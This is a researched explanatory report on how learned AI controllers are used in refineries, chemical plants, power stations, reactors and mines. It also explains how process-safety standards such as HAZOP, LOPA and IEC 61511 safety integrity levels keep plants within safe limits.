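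Hydrogen sulfide is the main hazard here. It smells of rotten eggs at very low concentrations, but at about 100 parts per million it dulls the sense of smell within minutes, so people stop noticing it. At several hundred parts per million it can make a person collapse, and at around 1,000 it can kill almost immediately. It is also flammable and heavier than air, so a leak can collect in low places. An acid gas removal unit concentrates the hydrogen sulfide in natural gas, so a leak from the second column can be much more toxic than a leak of the original gas.

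The agents save money by circulating less amine and using less steam. If they cut either too far, hydrogen sulfide remains in the gas leaving the absorber and flows on to equipment and customers unprepared for it. A control error could also cause the absorber to lose the liquid at its bottom, which keeps high-pressure gas out of the amine line. Without that liquid, the gas can blow through into vessels built for much lower pressure. Such a plant would normally have a trip to prevent this.

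The savings at Fadhili may still be safe. Operators often circulate more amine than they need, to be ready for a hot day or a change in the feed, and a better controller can reduce the excess without letting more hydrogen sulfide through. Checking this would require measurements of hydrogen sulfide in the treated gas before and after the change, including the worst hours, but Yokogawa's announcement does not mention hydrogen sulfide.

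Yokogawa also doesn't say how many agents there are, what each one may adjust or within what limits. It gives no baseline for the savings, so the comparison could be with operators or with conventional controllers, and it doesn't report how long the measurements lasted. It doesn't explain how the agents coordinate either, which matters because their decisions interact. For instance, an agent that saves steam can leave more acid gas in the returning amine, and another agent would then have to circulate more amine.

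This kind of controller has become easier to buy. Yokogawa started selling FKDPP as a service for separate small industrial computers in February 2023. In *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), it announced that AI functions would come as standard in the new version of CENTUM, its main control system, from November 19, 2026. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a summary written by AI agents, the AI now runs as a block inside the controller that runs the plant's ordinary loops, and operators follow it from their usual screens as they would a PID loop. Plants that have the function may not use it, since someone still has to build a simulator and train a model for each process. At Yokkaichi, the whole project took a year and a half.

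### Larger units at Kawasaki

The refiner ENEOS, another part of the same group, uses a learned controller that adjusts more valves. ENEOS has worked with Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, on systems for its Kawasaki refinery since 2018. The first system runs a unit that extracts butadiene. It went into continuous operation in January 2023, after a two-day trial in 2021 and repeated tests. According to ENEOS (2023), the system uses 363 sensors, monitors 13 key quantities such as temperatures, pressures and product properties, and adjusts nine valves at once.

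A year later the companies moved on to crude distillation, the step that splits crude oil into fractions for the rest of the refinery. According to ENEOS (2024), the system has run continuously since January 2024, tracking 24 quantities, adjusting 13 valves and monitoring as many as 930 sensors. Its main job is to steady the unit when the refinery changes its throughput or switches to a different crude. A switch is difficult because each crude has its own mix of light and heavy components, so the temperatures and flows that suited the last one may be wrong for the next. ENEOS published a chart of the system keeping a key quantity stable during a switch.

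This is a harder test than holding a column steady on a constant feed. A learned model is also more likely to be wrong here, since a refinery may buy a crude unlike any in the model's data. A mistake could be serious, because a crude unit contains a large amount of hot, flammable oil, and when it trips, much of the refinery loses its feed.

ENEOS says that both systems are more efficient than manual operation, and that the crude unit is also more stable. Neither release gives a percentage for the gain. They also don't explain how the system learns, what limits it has, what takes over if it fails, or whether "adjusting" a valve means setting its position or changing the setpoint of the PID loop that moves it. The companies say a main reason for the project is to depend less on technicians' varying skill, so energy savings may not be the best measure of its success. ENEOS's undated page *Automatic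 plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes both systems as in regular operation.

### Advice at Marl and Antwerp

Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical company, leaves decisions to its operators. Its COMPAS system recommends how to run plants that make 1-butene, a chemical raw material, at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. As at Yokkaichi, the task is to separate hydrocarbons with similar properties, which takes a lot of energy.

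As Evonik explained in November 2026, engineers first built a physical simulation and checked it against real operating data. Because plant records cover only a small part of the conditions a plant could be in, they used the simulation to calculate more than a million operating scenarios, then trained AI models to reproduce the results. The simulation can take hours to find an efficient way to run the plant, while the trained models give operators a recommendation on a dashboard within seconds.

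Training on simulated scenarios gives the models examples of conditions that have rarely or never occurred at the plant. However, model-plant mismatch can arise because the simulation differs from the plant or because the trained model differs from the simulation. Simulating more scenarios reduces only the second error.

Evonik reports that the first applications cut steam use per unit of product by about 6 per cent and carbon dioxide emissions by more than 8.8 per cent. The two figures presumably cover different things, since a cut in steam alone should lower the emissions from steam by about the same share. The team thinks savings of 9 to 18 per cent are possible in the long run.

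Evonik says that such plants often keep a safety margin to make sure they meet the product specification, and COMPAS finds the best balance between specification and energy use. As in the ethanol example, this margin protects product quality, not equipment.

### Ruwais and Jingbo

The boldest claims come from the projects with the fewest results so far. The petrochemical company Borouge and the automation company Honeywell ran trials at Borouge's Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi in 2025, and in January 2026 they announced that they had completed a proof of concept in live production. *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) reports that the results "indicate the potential" for up to 20 per cent more efficiency, 20 per cent less downtime and up to 15 per cent lower operating costs. These figures are projections, and the announcement gives no baseline and does not say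 which process the AI controlled or for how long.

Honeywell (2026) introduced the product in June as Experion Cognition. It deals mainly with abnormal situations, making recommendations and some automated decisions, but Honeywell does not say which decisions it may carry out without an operator. In several pilots it predicted alarms an average of 5 to 10 minutes in advance. That could be very useful if it misses few real alarms and predicts few that never come, but Honeywell does not report how often it does either. The company also expects the product to let each operator take responsibility for more of the plant, though an owner who uses it that way will have fewer people available when it fails.

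Honeywell's head of process automation said that the product "brings autonomous control rooms into production". According to the same release, Borouge will continue to demonstrate the technology and assess whether to extend it. Borouge's chief operating officer called the project the petrochemical industry's first AI autonomous operations, although ENEOS had by then been running its butadiene unit continuously with AI for more than three years.

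In China, the automation company SUPCON is working with Jingbo Petrochemical. SUPCON's TPT is a large time-series model, which learns from long sequences of measurements to predict what comes next, much as a language model predicts the next word. The headline of PR Newswire's *中控技术TPT获人民日报报道 赋能京博石化迈向AI驱动自主运行* (2026) presents Jingbo as moving toward AI-driven autonomous operation, not as having achieved it. Engineers can use the model's predictions to warn an operator, advise one or drive an optimizer, so the type of model is not enough to determine how much control it has over the plant.

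### How much have owners handed over?

| Plant and process | Authority | Baseline | Result | Who reported it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials, Yokkaichi: butadiene column | Closed loop, 2 valves | Manual control | About 40% less steam for holding the level | ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa | Routine use after more than four years |
| ENEOS, Kawasaki: butadiene extraction | Closed loop, 9 valves | Manual control | "Higher economy and efficiency", no figure | ENEOS and Preferred Networks | Continuous since January 2023 |
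| ENEOS, Kawasaki: crude distillation | Closed loop, 13 valves | Manual control | More stable and efficient, no figure | ENEOS and Preferred Networks | Continuous since January 2024 |
| Aramco, Fadhili: acid gas removal | Closed loop, several agents | Unclear | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power | Yokogawa | Running, with evaluation under way in October 2025 |
| Evonik Oxeno, Marl and Antwerp: 1-butene | Advisory | Earlier operation | About 6% less steam per unit of product | Evonik | In use, November 2026 |
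| Borouge, Ruwais: process unclear | Recommendations and some automated decisions | Unclear | Projections only | Borouge and Honeywell | Proof of concept complete, wider use under assessment |
| Jingbo Petrochemical: process unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | PR Newswire | "Moving toward" autonomous operation, November 2026 |

Owners have given learned controllers real authority, but only over small parts of their plants. Each closed-loop system runs one column or one unit. The largest known controller moves 13 valves, while a large refinery has thousands.

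The percentages in the table are not directly comparable. Evonik's 6 per cent is a reduction in steam per unit of product, while the 40 per cent at Yokkaichi covers only the steam used to hold the level, so Evonik's saving could be the larger of the two.

The published evidence is most detailed for the column where the controller operates only two valves. The controller on the crude unit at Kawasaki operates the most valves, but there is no published figure for its gain. Every result comes from a company that sells the controller or operates the plant. The results may still be true, and an operator that keeps a controller running for years presumably finds it useful. But companies choose what to announce, and they probably wouldn't issue a press release about a project that ended after a bad month.

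The most useful safety data would be counts of trips and other demands on the protective equipment before and after the learned controller took over. Plants normally log these events, and the owners could publish the counts without revealing anything about their algorithms.

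## Where are learned controllers used in mines and power stations?

Some power stations let learned controllers adjust gas turbines directly, and one product does so every two seconds. DeepThermal, a system for coal boilers, only advises operators, and so does the best-documented learned system at a copper mine. No commercial nuclear station appears to have given a learned controller authority over reactor power.

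### A coal boiler with up to 100 settings

A coal-fired station grinds coal to powder and blows it into a furnace with air. The heat turns water into steam, which drives a turbine. Zhan and colleagues, who built DeepThermal, count 70 to 100 main settings, including valve and baffle positions. Coal and air enter the furnace through 20 to 48 openings, and the air valves need precise adjustment to keep a large fireball in the middle. Too much air carries heat up the chimney, while too little leaves coal unburned and produces carbon monoxide. Unburned fuel can collect in a furnace and explode, so the most efficient setting is close to a dangerous one.

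Zhan and colleagues could not build an accurate physical simulator, partly because some of the furnace is too hot for sensors, so they trained a recurrent neural network on one or two years of plant records, with a reading every 20 to 30 seconds. They left out older records because the equipment had changed. The network's predictions for grinding feed into those for burning, which feed into those for steam, in the same order as the physical process. Its typical error was about 60 per cent lower than that of a standard recurrent network, but a low average error doesn't show how well the network predicts the effect of settings that operators never tried.

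The controller learns partly from the records and partly from runs on this simulator. Its reward is

0.8 × combustion efficiency + 0.2 × reduction in nitrogen oxides.

The training uses penalties to enforce limits on load, furnace pressure and temperature. It adds up the penalties, using weights that experts chose, and keeps the expected total below a threshold. Because the threshold applies only to the total, a policy can offset a worse pressure record with a better temperature record.

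### Two checks on simulated data

Operators tend to reuse the same settings, so plant records contain few unusual combinations. The simulator can wrongly predict excellent results for such combinations, and the policy may then learn to favor them, which is the usual danger in offline reinforcement learning. To prevent this, Zhan and colleagues check each simulated step twice before using it to train the policy.

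The first check tests the simulator's sensitivity by making several small random changes to its inputs and measuring how much the predictions vary. If they vary too much, the algorithm discards the step. Suppose opening an air valve by another 0.1 per cent changes the predicted efficiency by 0.001 points in one situation and 2 points in another. The second prediction probably comes from a poor fit, because a real furnace is unlikely to react so sharply.

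The second check measures how close the step is to recorded operation. Another neural network gives each combination of state and settings a score p, which is higher for combinations that are common in the records. If p is below a threshold l, the step stays in the training data but its reward r shrinks to

r / (1 + κ(l − p)),

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. With κ at 5, the value in the paper's benchmark tests, a step that scores 0.2 below the threshold keeps half its reward. The algorithm doesn't discard such steps, because a simulator can be right about rare conditions if the pattern is simple. A policy that never left the records would also have trouble beating the operators who produced them.

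Neither check catches every error. A neural network's predictions can be smooth and stable but wrong, and these pass the first check. The second check reduces the reward for unfamiliar steps but does not change their predicted safety penalties. If the simulator wrongly predicts that an unfamiliar step is safe, the policy still learns that it is safe, only less rewarding. Both checks apply only during training, so they do not screen the recommendations that operators later see.

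Someone also has to choose the thresholds. Zhan and colleagues tried several on a simulated running robot. A looser sensitivity threshold worked better with varied training data, and a stricter one with unvaried data. Boiler records are probably closer to the unvaried data, but engineers can't test a range of thresholds on a working furnace to make sure.

### Half a percentage point in an hour

Zhan and colleagues report that four Chinese power stations adopted DeepThermal: Nanning, Langfang, Shanxi Xingneng and Huadian Xinzhou Guangyu. For each setting, the software shows its recommended value below the current one, marking large differences in red and medium ones in yellow. The system is advisory because operators make the changes themselves, but an operator facing dozens of recommendations can hardly judge their combined effect.

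The paper gives results for six tests at two of the stations, most lasting 60 to 90 minutes. At Nanning, the maximum rise in efficiency was 0.31 to 0.52 percentage points, depending on the load. At Langfang, in July 2020, it was 0.51 to 0.65 points. Other measurements at Langfang support a real improvement. The unburned carbon in the ash fell from 0.56 to 0.38 per cent in one test, and the exhaust gas cooled from 136.7 to 128.1 °C in another.

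These figures probably overstate the lasting gain, because each compares the highest efficiency during the test with the value at the start. Efficiency fluctuates, so the highest value in an hour would usually be above the first even if nobody changed a setting. The tests had no comparison period in which operators tried equally hard without the software. An hour is also too short to show whether ash builds up on the boiler tubes or the furnace wears faster.

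Later literature adds little about the four stations. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists DeepThermal as a real deployment but gives no newer results. Zhan has since applied the same kind of RL to data-center cooling, in a 2025 paper cited in *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026). DeepThermal's design allows for retraining every few months as equipment ages, so any station that still uses it may now have a different policy from the one tested.

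GE sells boiler software called BoilerOpt that can adjust the boiler directly instead of only advising operators. According to GE's *Achieve business outcomes that matter*, it improves the ratio of air to fuel in closed loop.

### Gas turbines in closed loop

A gas turbine burns fuel in compressed air and uses the hot gas to spin its blades. Modern turbines mix the fuel with plenty of air before burning it, which keeps the flame cooler and produces less nitrogen oxide. But this flame is less stable, so the pressure in the combustor can start to fluctuate rapidly. Strong fluctuations can crack metal parts or put the flame out. According to *Autonomous Tuning and Firing Temperature Control*, the usual way to control the fluctuations is with a pilot flame, which has to be kept as small as possible to cut emissions. The best split of fuel between the pilot and main flames changes with the weather,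 the fuel gas and the age of the turbine.

Experts traditionally retune a turbine by hand after an outage, and the work can take a few days. GE Vernova's software instead sends adjustments to the turbine's controls every two seconds, according to the company's *GE Digital’s Autonomous Tuning Accelerates the Energy Transition with AI/ML*. POWER Magazine reports that the company estimates a fuel saving of 0.5 to 1 per cent. GE Vernova's *The Benefit of AI/ML Solutions for Aeroderivative Gas Turbine Efficiency* adds that safety-critical programming in the turbine's control system can limit what the software does.

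Siemens Energy uses RL for the same job. Power Progress' *Utilizing reinforcement learning tools for real-time optimization of aging gas turbines*, by one of the company's executives, estimates that a turbine would have had to run for about 100 years to supply the data RL normally needed. The company developed a method that learns from far fewer records. It also tested the controller at its gas turbine plant in Berlin before putting it into service, according to Siemens Energy's *GT Auto Tuner*.

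The largest reported installation is at the Jebel Ali power and desalination complex in Dubai. Its owner, the Dubai Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA), says the controller gives "real-time, autonomous control" and has added 28.9 megawatts across 14 turbines. That is about 2 megawatts per turbine, or roughly 1 per cent of a large turbine's output. DEWA's *Gas Turbine Intelligent Controller boosts power generation by 29 MW* (2026) also reports savings of 8.72 million dirhams (about $2.4 million) a year in operating costs and a one-off saving of about $10.6 million in capital spending.

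Much of the extra power probably doesn't come from RL. Siemens Energy describes two modules. One uses RL to adjust the fuel split and outlet temperature to reduce emissions and pressure fluctuations. The other recovers power that an aging turbine has lost by letting it run hotter, and uses a physical model to estimate the temperature of the gas entering the turbine, because no sensor can survive there. The two modules still depend on each other, since running the turbine hotter is only useful if its flame stays stable.

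An error in the learned module could cause violent pressure fluctuations within seconds. An error in the temperature estimate would do its damage more slowly and be harder to notice, because the turbine would run slightly too hot for months, wearing out its blades early. The operating saving at Jebel Ali is about $170,000 per turbine per year. If such an error caused $20 million in damage, an added risk of about 1 in 120 per turbine per year would cancel that saving.

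DEWA has also begun to control larger parts of the complex this way. Dubai Media Office's *DEWA and Siemens Energy Launch Phase Two of AI Plant Intelligent Controller* (2025) reports that the first phase of a closed-loop controller for power blocks improved efficiency by 2.2 per cent, and that DEWA has agreed to extend the controller to two more blocks. The announcement does not explain how the 2.2 per cent was measured or which of the block's controllers are learned.

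### Why AI only advises at commercial reactors

In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID Control*, Rigby, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe current nuclear control systems as typically classical, often with PID controllers. The AI already used in US plants serves purposes other than reactor control. Fierce Network's *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, an opinion piece critical of the trend, mentions two Constellation Energy reactors where AI helps plan maintenance and fuel use and monitors core temperatures. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *How Applied AI is Extending Nuclear Plant Operations and Capacity* presents human review as a common feature of the useful applications.

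One reason is that a learned controller would save little. Fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear power, and most stations run steadily at full output, so saving half a per cent of the fuel is worth much less than at a coal station. The worst accident, however, could damage the core and contaminate land far beyond the site. An owner would also need to convince a regulator that the controller is safe, and regulators are still working on less ambitious uses of AI. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes a joint project whose first subject was AI for real-time monitoring.

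A learned controller has, however, changed the power of a small research reactor. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes an experiment with PUR-1, a low-power reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. The researchers first used an automatic control loop to adjust the reactor's power from Idaho, then added an RL model to the loop. The system smoothed out small power fluctuations by sending instructions to move an auxiliary control rod, and nobody on site moved a rod by hand. The reactor's safety systems could override it throughout. The experiment shows that a learned model can be connected to a real reactor and work, but correcting small fluctuations at low power is much easier than handling a fault at a commercial plant.

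The economic case for learned controllers could become stronger with new kinds of reactor. A microreactor produces so little power that the wages of a full control-room crew could make it unprofitable. In *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues (2025) argue that such reactors will need autonomous control to keep operating costs down. They trained RL controllers in simulation to turn the drums that regulate a microreactor's power as demand changed. The University of Michigan's *Reinforcement learning for nuclear microreactor control* (2025) reports that these controllers followed demand at least as well as a PID controller, and had lower errors when sensor readings were imperfect. It also reports "up to 150% lower control costs", which can't be an ordinary percentage reduction because a 100 per cent reduction would already bring the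 cost to zero. The university says that the technique needs extensive validation before real use.

Large reactors may also need to vary their output more as electricity prices fluctuate, and Rigby and colleagues give this as the reason for their work. *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026) describes a partnership between Microsoft and the US Department of Energy that includes work on automating reactor control at national laboratories.

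### A copper mill that could run faster

In a copper concentrator, mills grind the ore and flotation cells then separate the copper minerals. Chemicals make these minerals stick to air bubbles, which carry them to the surface as froth. Freeport-McMoRan began using machine learning at its concentrator in Bagdad, Arizona, in 2018. The most detailed account is *Inside a mining company’s AI transformation* by McKinsey, the consulting firm that helped build the system and so has an interest in its success.

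The staff had used one set of permitted ranges for the mill's 42 settings because they thought all the ore was one type. Judging by the data, there were seven. The team built a model from thousands of decision trees to predict performance, then added an optimizer called TROI, which tries many combinations of settings, keeps the best and varies them again. TROI issued new recommendations every 12 hours. Metallurgists reviewed them, rejected those they didn't trust and passed the rest to the operators. Some early recommendations exposed faulty sensors or mistakes in TROI's logic. After several weeks of corrections, the metallurgists were accepting more than 80 per cent of the recommendations.

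TROI's most valuable recommendation was to feed the mill faster. The staff hesitated because this could shrink the ore stockpile below the minimum they had always kept. They tried it on October 19, 2018, and copper production immediately rose by 5 per cent. The old minimum turned out to be unnecessary, but TROI would have made the same recommendation even if the minimum had been necessary, because its model did not include that limit. In this case a mistake would have meant a few hours of lost production, and managers had ruled out any experiment with worker safety or the integrity of the equipment.

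It is hard to determine how much of the gain came from the software, because the mine also used more explosives, kept trucks waiting at the crusher and ran the crusher as full as possible. McKinsey Quarterly reports that throughput in one quarter was 10 per cent higher than in the quarter before, and that the share of copper recovered rose by one percentage point. With the same ore, those two changes should have raised production by about 11 per cent, but the article gives a rise of 5 per cent over several months. Poorer ore or different measurement periods could explain the gap. Freeport-McMoRan told investors in its filing for 2019 that the pilot had been successful and that it was extending the program across its mines in North and South America. In the filing, the company credited data science, machine learning and closer teamwork together, without giving a percentage for any of them.

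By 2025 Freeport-McMoRan was emphasizing other technology. Its *2025 Annual Report* highlights data analytics for leaching, in which a solution dissolves copper out of piled ore, and a fully driverless truck fleet at Bagdad. Rio Tinto and Vale have also used driverless trucks for years, but the trucks' systems control vehicles, not the process that separates the metal.

BHP uses machine learning as a sensor. Cameras above its iron ore conveyors in Western Australia detect oversized rocks and stray objects, and the results go straight into the process control system. S&P Global (2026) quotes a BHP executive as reporting 20 per cent less crusher downtime and almost 1 million extra tonnes of ore a year. A missed rock may jam the crusher, and too many false alarms may stop the conveyor unnecessarily.

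 BHP's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) describes AI in general terms, as a tool that helps its teams make better decisions.

Flotation suits a learned controller because operators rarely know exactly what is in the ore. *AI-Driven Optimization under Uncertainty for Mineral Processing Operations* (2025) treats flotation control as choosing settings while the cell's true state is uncertain. It tests this approach on a simplified simulation of one cell and leaves tests on real equipment to future work.

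Most errors in grinding and flotation waste ore, energy or time, but a few can release toxic gas. Some concentrators separate copper from molybdenum with sodium hydrosulfide, which gives off hydrogen sulfide if the mixture becomes too acidic. A controller that sets the acidity there needs much tighter limits than one that sets the feed rate.

### When the controller sets the air supply

Underground ventilation is more dangerous to optimize. Fans bring in fresh air and remove diesel fumes, blasting gases and, in many coal mines, methane. They use a lot of electricity, and the power they need rises roughly with the cube of the airflow, so halving the flow can cut fan power by almost seven-eighths. Ventilation on demand saves power by sending less air to places where nobody is working. Simple systems follow rules, such as raising the fan speed when a tag reader detects a vehicle. A learned controller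 could instead predict where people and machines will need air.

In a metal mine with no methane, reducing the airflow in an empty tunnel may do no harm as long as the fans clear the tunnel before anyone returns. Coal, however, keeps releasing methane even when the tunnel is empty, and methane can explode at concentrations of about 5 to 15 per cent in air.

Suppose 0.1 cubic metres of methane a second enter a dead-end tunnel with a volume of 1,000 cubic metres. With 20 cubic metres of fresh air a second, the methane settles at about 0.5 per cent, and with half as much air it settles at about 1 per cent. If the air stops, the average concentration reaches 5 per cent in less than eight minutes. Methane is lighter than air, so it could reach that level near the roof even sooner. A controller that wrongly treats the tunnel as safe to leave without air could create an explosive mixture before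 a crew has time to investigate, and a spark could then kill everyone nearby.

### Speed, harm and authority

| Use | Authority of the learned software | Possible harm from an error | How fast it could develop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper mill (TROI) | Advice every 12 hours | Lost copper, overloaded mill | Minutes to hours |
| Coal boiler (DeepThermal) | Advice that operators enter | Wasted coal, more pollution, at worst a furnace explosion | Seconds to minutes |
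| Gas turbine tuning | Closed loop | Lost flame, cracked parts, worn blades | Seconds for the flame, months for wear |
| Research reactor (PUR-1) | Closed loop in an experiment, through one auxiliary rod | Unwanted power change, limited by the safety systems | Seconds |
| Commercial reactor | Advice and monitoring | Core damage and a radioactive release | Seconds to hours |
| Fans in a gassy coal mine | Depends on the mine | Methane explosion | Minutes |

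How much authority owners give the software depends on more than how slowly its errors develop. Gas turbine controllers act directly, although their errors are among the fastest to develop in the table. Advice would be useless because no operator could review a new fuel split every two seconds. The turbine's existing control system can also restrict the software, and most of the likely damage is to a machine that the owner can repair or replace.

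At the copper mill, the 12-hour interval gave metallurgists time to question each recommendation, and they found mistakes. DeepThermal's operators have much less time and many more numbers to check, so their approval is weaker protection even though both systems only give advice. Staff at a mine where software controlled the fans would have minutes to notice a mistake, but only if the methane sensors were working and in the right place.

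## How do process-safety standards keep a plant within safe limits?

Process-safety standards are based on the assumption that an ordinary controller will eventually fail. Engineers look for the ways a plant could go wrong, set limits on its operation, and add separate safeguards until an accident is rare enough to accept. The main international standard for automatic safeguards in process plants is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

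In an example reactor, two liquids combine and give off heat. Cooling water flows through a jacket around the vessel, and a temperature controller adjusts the water valve. If the cooling stops while the feed continues, the mixture gets hotter, reacts faster and produces more vapor, which can eventually build enough pressure to burst the vessel.

### Finding the scenario

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a series of meetings in which a team goes through the plant's drawings one section at a time. The team combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and pressure to describe deviations, for example "no flow" in the cooling line or "more pressure" in the reactor. For each deviation, the team identifies possible causes, the consequences and the existing safeguards.

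The reactor could lose its cooling because the water valve sticks, the pump stops, or the temperature sensor reads too low and the controller cuts the water. The stirrer could also lose its blades, which slows the transfer of heat to the jacket. The British safety regulator HSE therefore recommends measuring the torque on the stirrer, since a shaft without blades still turns at the right speed. It also recommends measuring the flow of cooling water, not just whether the pump is running.

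The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires US plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals to do a hazard study. The current text of the rule, eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, accepts HAZOP among other methods. The study team must include someone with experience of that process, and a team must update the study at least every five years. According to the guidance attached to the rule, the result depends on good judgement and on the team's assumptions. Any scenario the team misses will also be missing from the later calculations.

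### Setting the limits

Engineers next decide at what pressure each safeguard should act. For the reactor, they might choose these values:

| Pressure | Response |
|---|---|
| 9–10 bar | Normal operation |
| 11.5 bar | An alarm sounds, and an operator restores the cooling or cuts the feed |
| 13 bar | The safety instrumented system closes the feed valves |
| 15 bar, the vessel's design pressure | The relief valve opens |

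The gaps between these values have to allow for how fast the pressure rises. At 0.1 bar a minute, the operator has 15 minutes between the alarm and the trip. At 1 bar a minute, the operator has only 90 seconds, which is probably too little time to find the cause and correct it.

The trip point must also be set some way below the pressure limit, because the liquids already in the reactor keep reacting after the feed stops. If this reaction raises the pressure by another 1.2 bar, a trip at 13 bar holds the peak to 14.2 bar, while a trip at 14 bar would let it reach 15.2 bar without the relief valve. An owner who wants to run closer to the limit therefore can't simply raise the trip point to avoid shutdowns.

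According to HSE, a trip should normally stay active until someone resets it. An interlock, such as one that keeps the feed valve shut when there is no cooling water, releases by itself once the required conditions are met.

### Multiplying the failures

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) estimates how often a scenario would get past all its safeguards. Suppose the temperature controller fails and stops the cooling once in ten years. The trip fails once in 100 demands, and so does the relief valve. Leaving out the operator for now, the expected number of accidents a year is

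0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000 years. The trip would fail to stop the pressure once in 1,000 years, and the relief valve would then fail in one of every 100 such cases.

Engineers usually run this calculation in reverse to find out how reliable the trip must be. If the company accepts one such accident in 100,000 years, and the controller and relief valve alone would give one in 1,000, the trip must reduce the risk by a factor of 100. Easton follows this order for a system that protects against the loss of sour gas, which is natural gas containing hydrogen sulfide, and considers other safeguards only to determine how much protection the new system must add. LOPA is one of several methods covered in IEC (2016), the part of IEC 61511 on setting reliability targets. Others include event trees and a matrix of safety layers.

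The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Ed Marszal of the consultancy Kenexis, who has worked on the US committee for these standards since 1994, points to a note in IEC 61511 about plugging, where deposits from the process can block both a relief valve and the safety system's sensors. If one blockage disables both of the reactor's safeguards on one demand in 1,000, they fail together about 11 times as often as calculated, and the vessel bursts about once every 9,000 years.

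The three input figures are also rough. If each one is too optimistic by a factor of three, the true accident rate is 27 times the estimate, or one accident in about 3,700 years. A plant may also have many such scenarios, and 50 of them, each causing one accident in 100,000 years, add up to one accident in 2,000 years. No plant runs long enough to check these numbers directly, so engineers rely on tests and on failure records for individual parts.

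A relief valve that works can still cause harm if it discharges somewhere unsafe, as happened at Texas City. Analysts who count the valve as a success in a layer of protection analysis (LOPA) therefore have to assume that its discharge goes somewhere safe.

### Where the trip's 1 in 100 comes from

A trip's sensor, logic or valve can fail without anyone noticing. For example, a feed valve that has rusted open looks normal until it has to close.

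Suppose undetected failures of this kind occur at a rate of 0.02 a year, or once in 50 years, and technicians test the whole trip every year. Right after a test, the chance that the trip is broken is close to zero. It then rises steadily to about 0.02 just before the next test. With λ as the failure rate and T as the time between tests, the average probability of failure on demand is approximately

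λT / 2 = 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01.

Testing every six months would halve this to 0.005, while testing every two years would double both this figure, to 0.02, and the accident rate. HSE's rule of thumb is to test about ten times as often as the system fails or has to act. A yearly test just meets this rule if the controller causes a demand once in ten years.

The formula also assumes that the test finds every fault. If it misses a tenth of them, and those remain until someone replaces the equipment after ten years, the average rises to 0.019:

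(0.9 × 0.02 × 1 / 2) + (0.1 × 0.02 × 10 / 2) = 0.019.

HSE wants proof tests to run from the process connection to the valve and, where possible, under the conditions expected at a trip. Moving the valve partway during normal operation can reveal some faults, but HSE does not count it as a proof test.

According to HSE, the valve and its actuator are frequently the least reliable part of a trip system. Engineers can fit a spring that closes the valve if it loses air or power. The control valve may not shut off the flow tightly enough, so the trip often needs its own valve. With three pressure sensors, the logic can trip the plant when any two show unsafe pressure, so one faulty sensor can't shut down the plant or prevent a trip.

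### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61511 is the process industry's version of a more general standard, IEC 61508, which covers electrical and electronic safety systems in any industry. Makers of sensors and logic units also use IEC 61508. Its second edition, IEC (2010), replaced the first edition of 1998. Voting closed on November 13, 2026 on part 1 of the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). A new combined set of all parts of IEC 61511, IEC's *Functional safety* (2026), is dated June 2026.

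Both standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL):

| SIL | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A value exactly on a boundary belongs to the lower SIL. The reactor trip's unrounded average is 0.0099, just below the 0.01 boundary, so it barely qualifies for SIL 2. If technicians do the yearly test a month late, the average over that period rises to nearly 0.011, which is only SIL 1.

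The two columns differ because a safety function that has to act often behaves differently from one that rarely does. Low demand means no more than one demand a year. Suppose the same reactor needs its trip ten times a year. The trip breaks only once in 50 years, and the next demand reveals the fault, so with prompt repairs it can fail to act only about once in 50 years. Multiplying ten demands a year by the 0.01 probability of failure on demand would overstate this as once in ten years. For high demand, the useful figure is therefore the rate at which the trip breaks, here 0.02 a year, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is SIL 1.

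A failure to act once in 50 years is still 20 times as frequent as in the original example, where the trip failed to act once in 1,000 years. Any controller, learned or not, makes the same trip less protective if it causes more demands.

To achieve a SIL, a safety system must have a low enough failure rate and also meet the standards' requirements for how companies specify, design, check, operate and modify it. These requirements are needed because spare hardware cannot prevent a fault that every copy of the software shares, such as a programmer entering 31 bar instead of 13. For the reactor, the specification would include the trip pressure, the valves to close, the time allowed and the conditions for a reset. Staff also need rules for overrides, since a trip that someone has bypassed for maintenance gives no protection.

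### How much credit can ordinary control get?

The reactor's alarm runs through the basic process control system, and an operator who responds to it could prevent the trip. HSE says an operator typically fails to take the right action 1 time in 10, or 1 time in 100 at best, with exceptional care over training and alarm design. Counting the operator's response as a safeguard, at the typical failure rate, would reduce the reactor's calculated accident rate from one in 100,000 years to one in a million years.

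Clause 9.3.2 of IEC 61511, which Marszal reads out on the Kenexis podcast, allows a protection layer in the ordinary control system to reduce the calculated risk by a factor of 10 at most. This cap applies to a learned controller in that system too, however good its record. The protection layer must also be independent of whatever caused the problem. For example, an alarm that relied on the same faulty sensor as the controller would not reduce the calculated risk at all.

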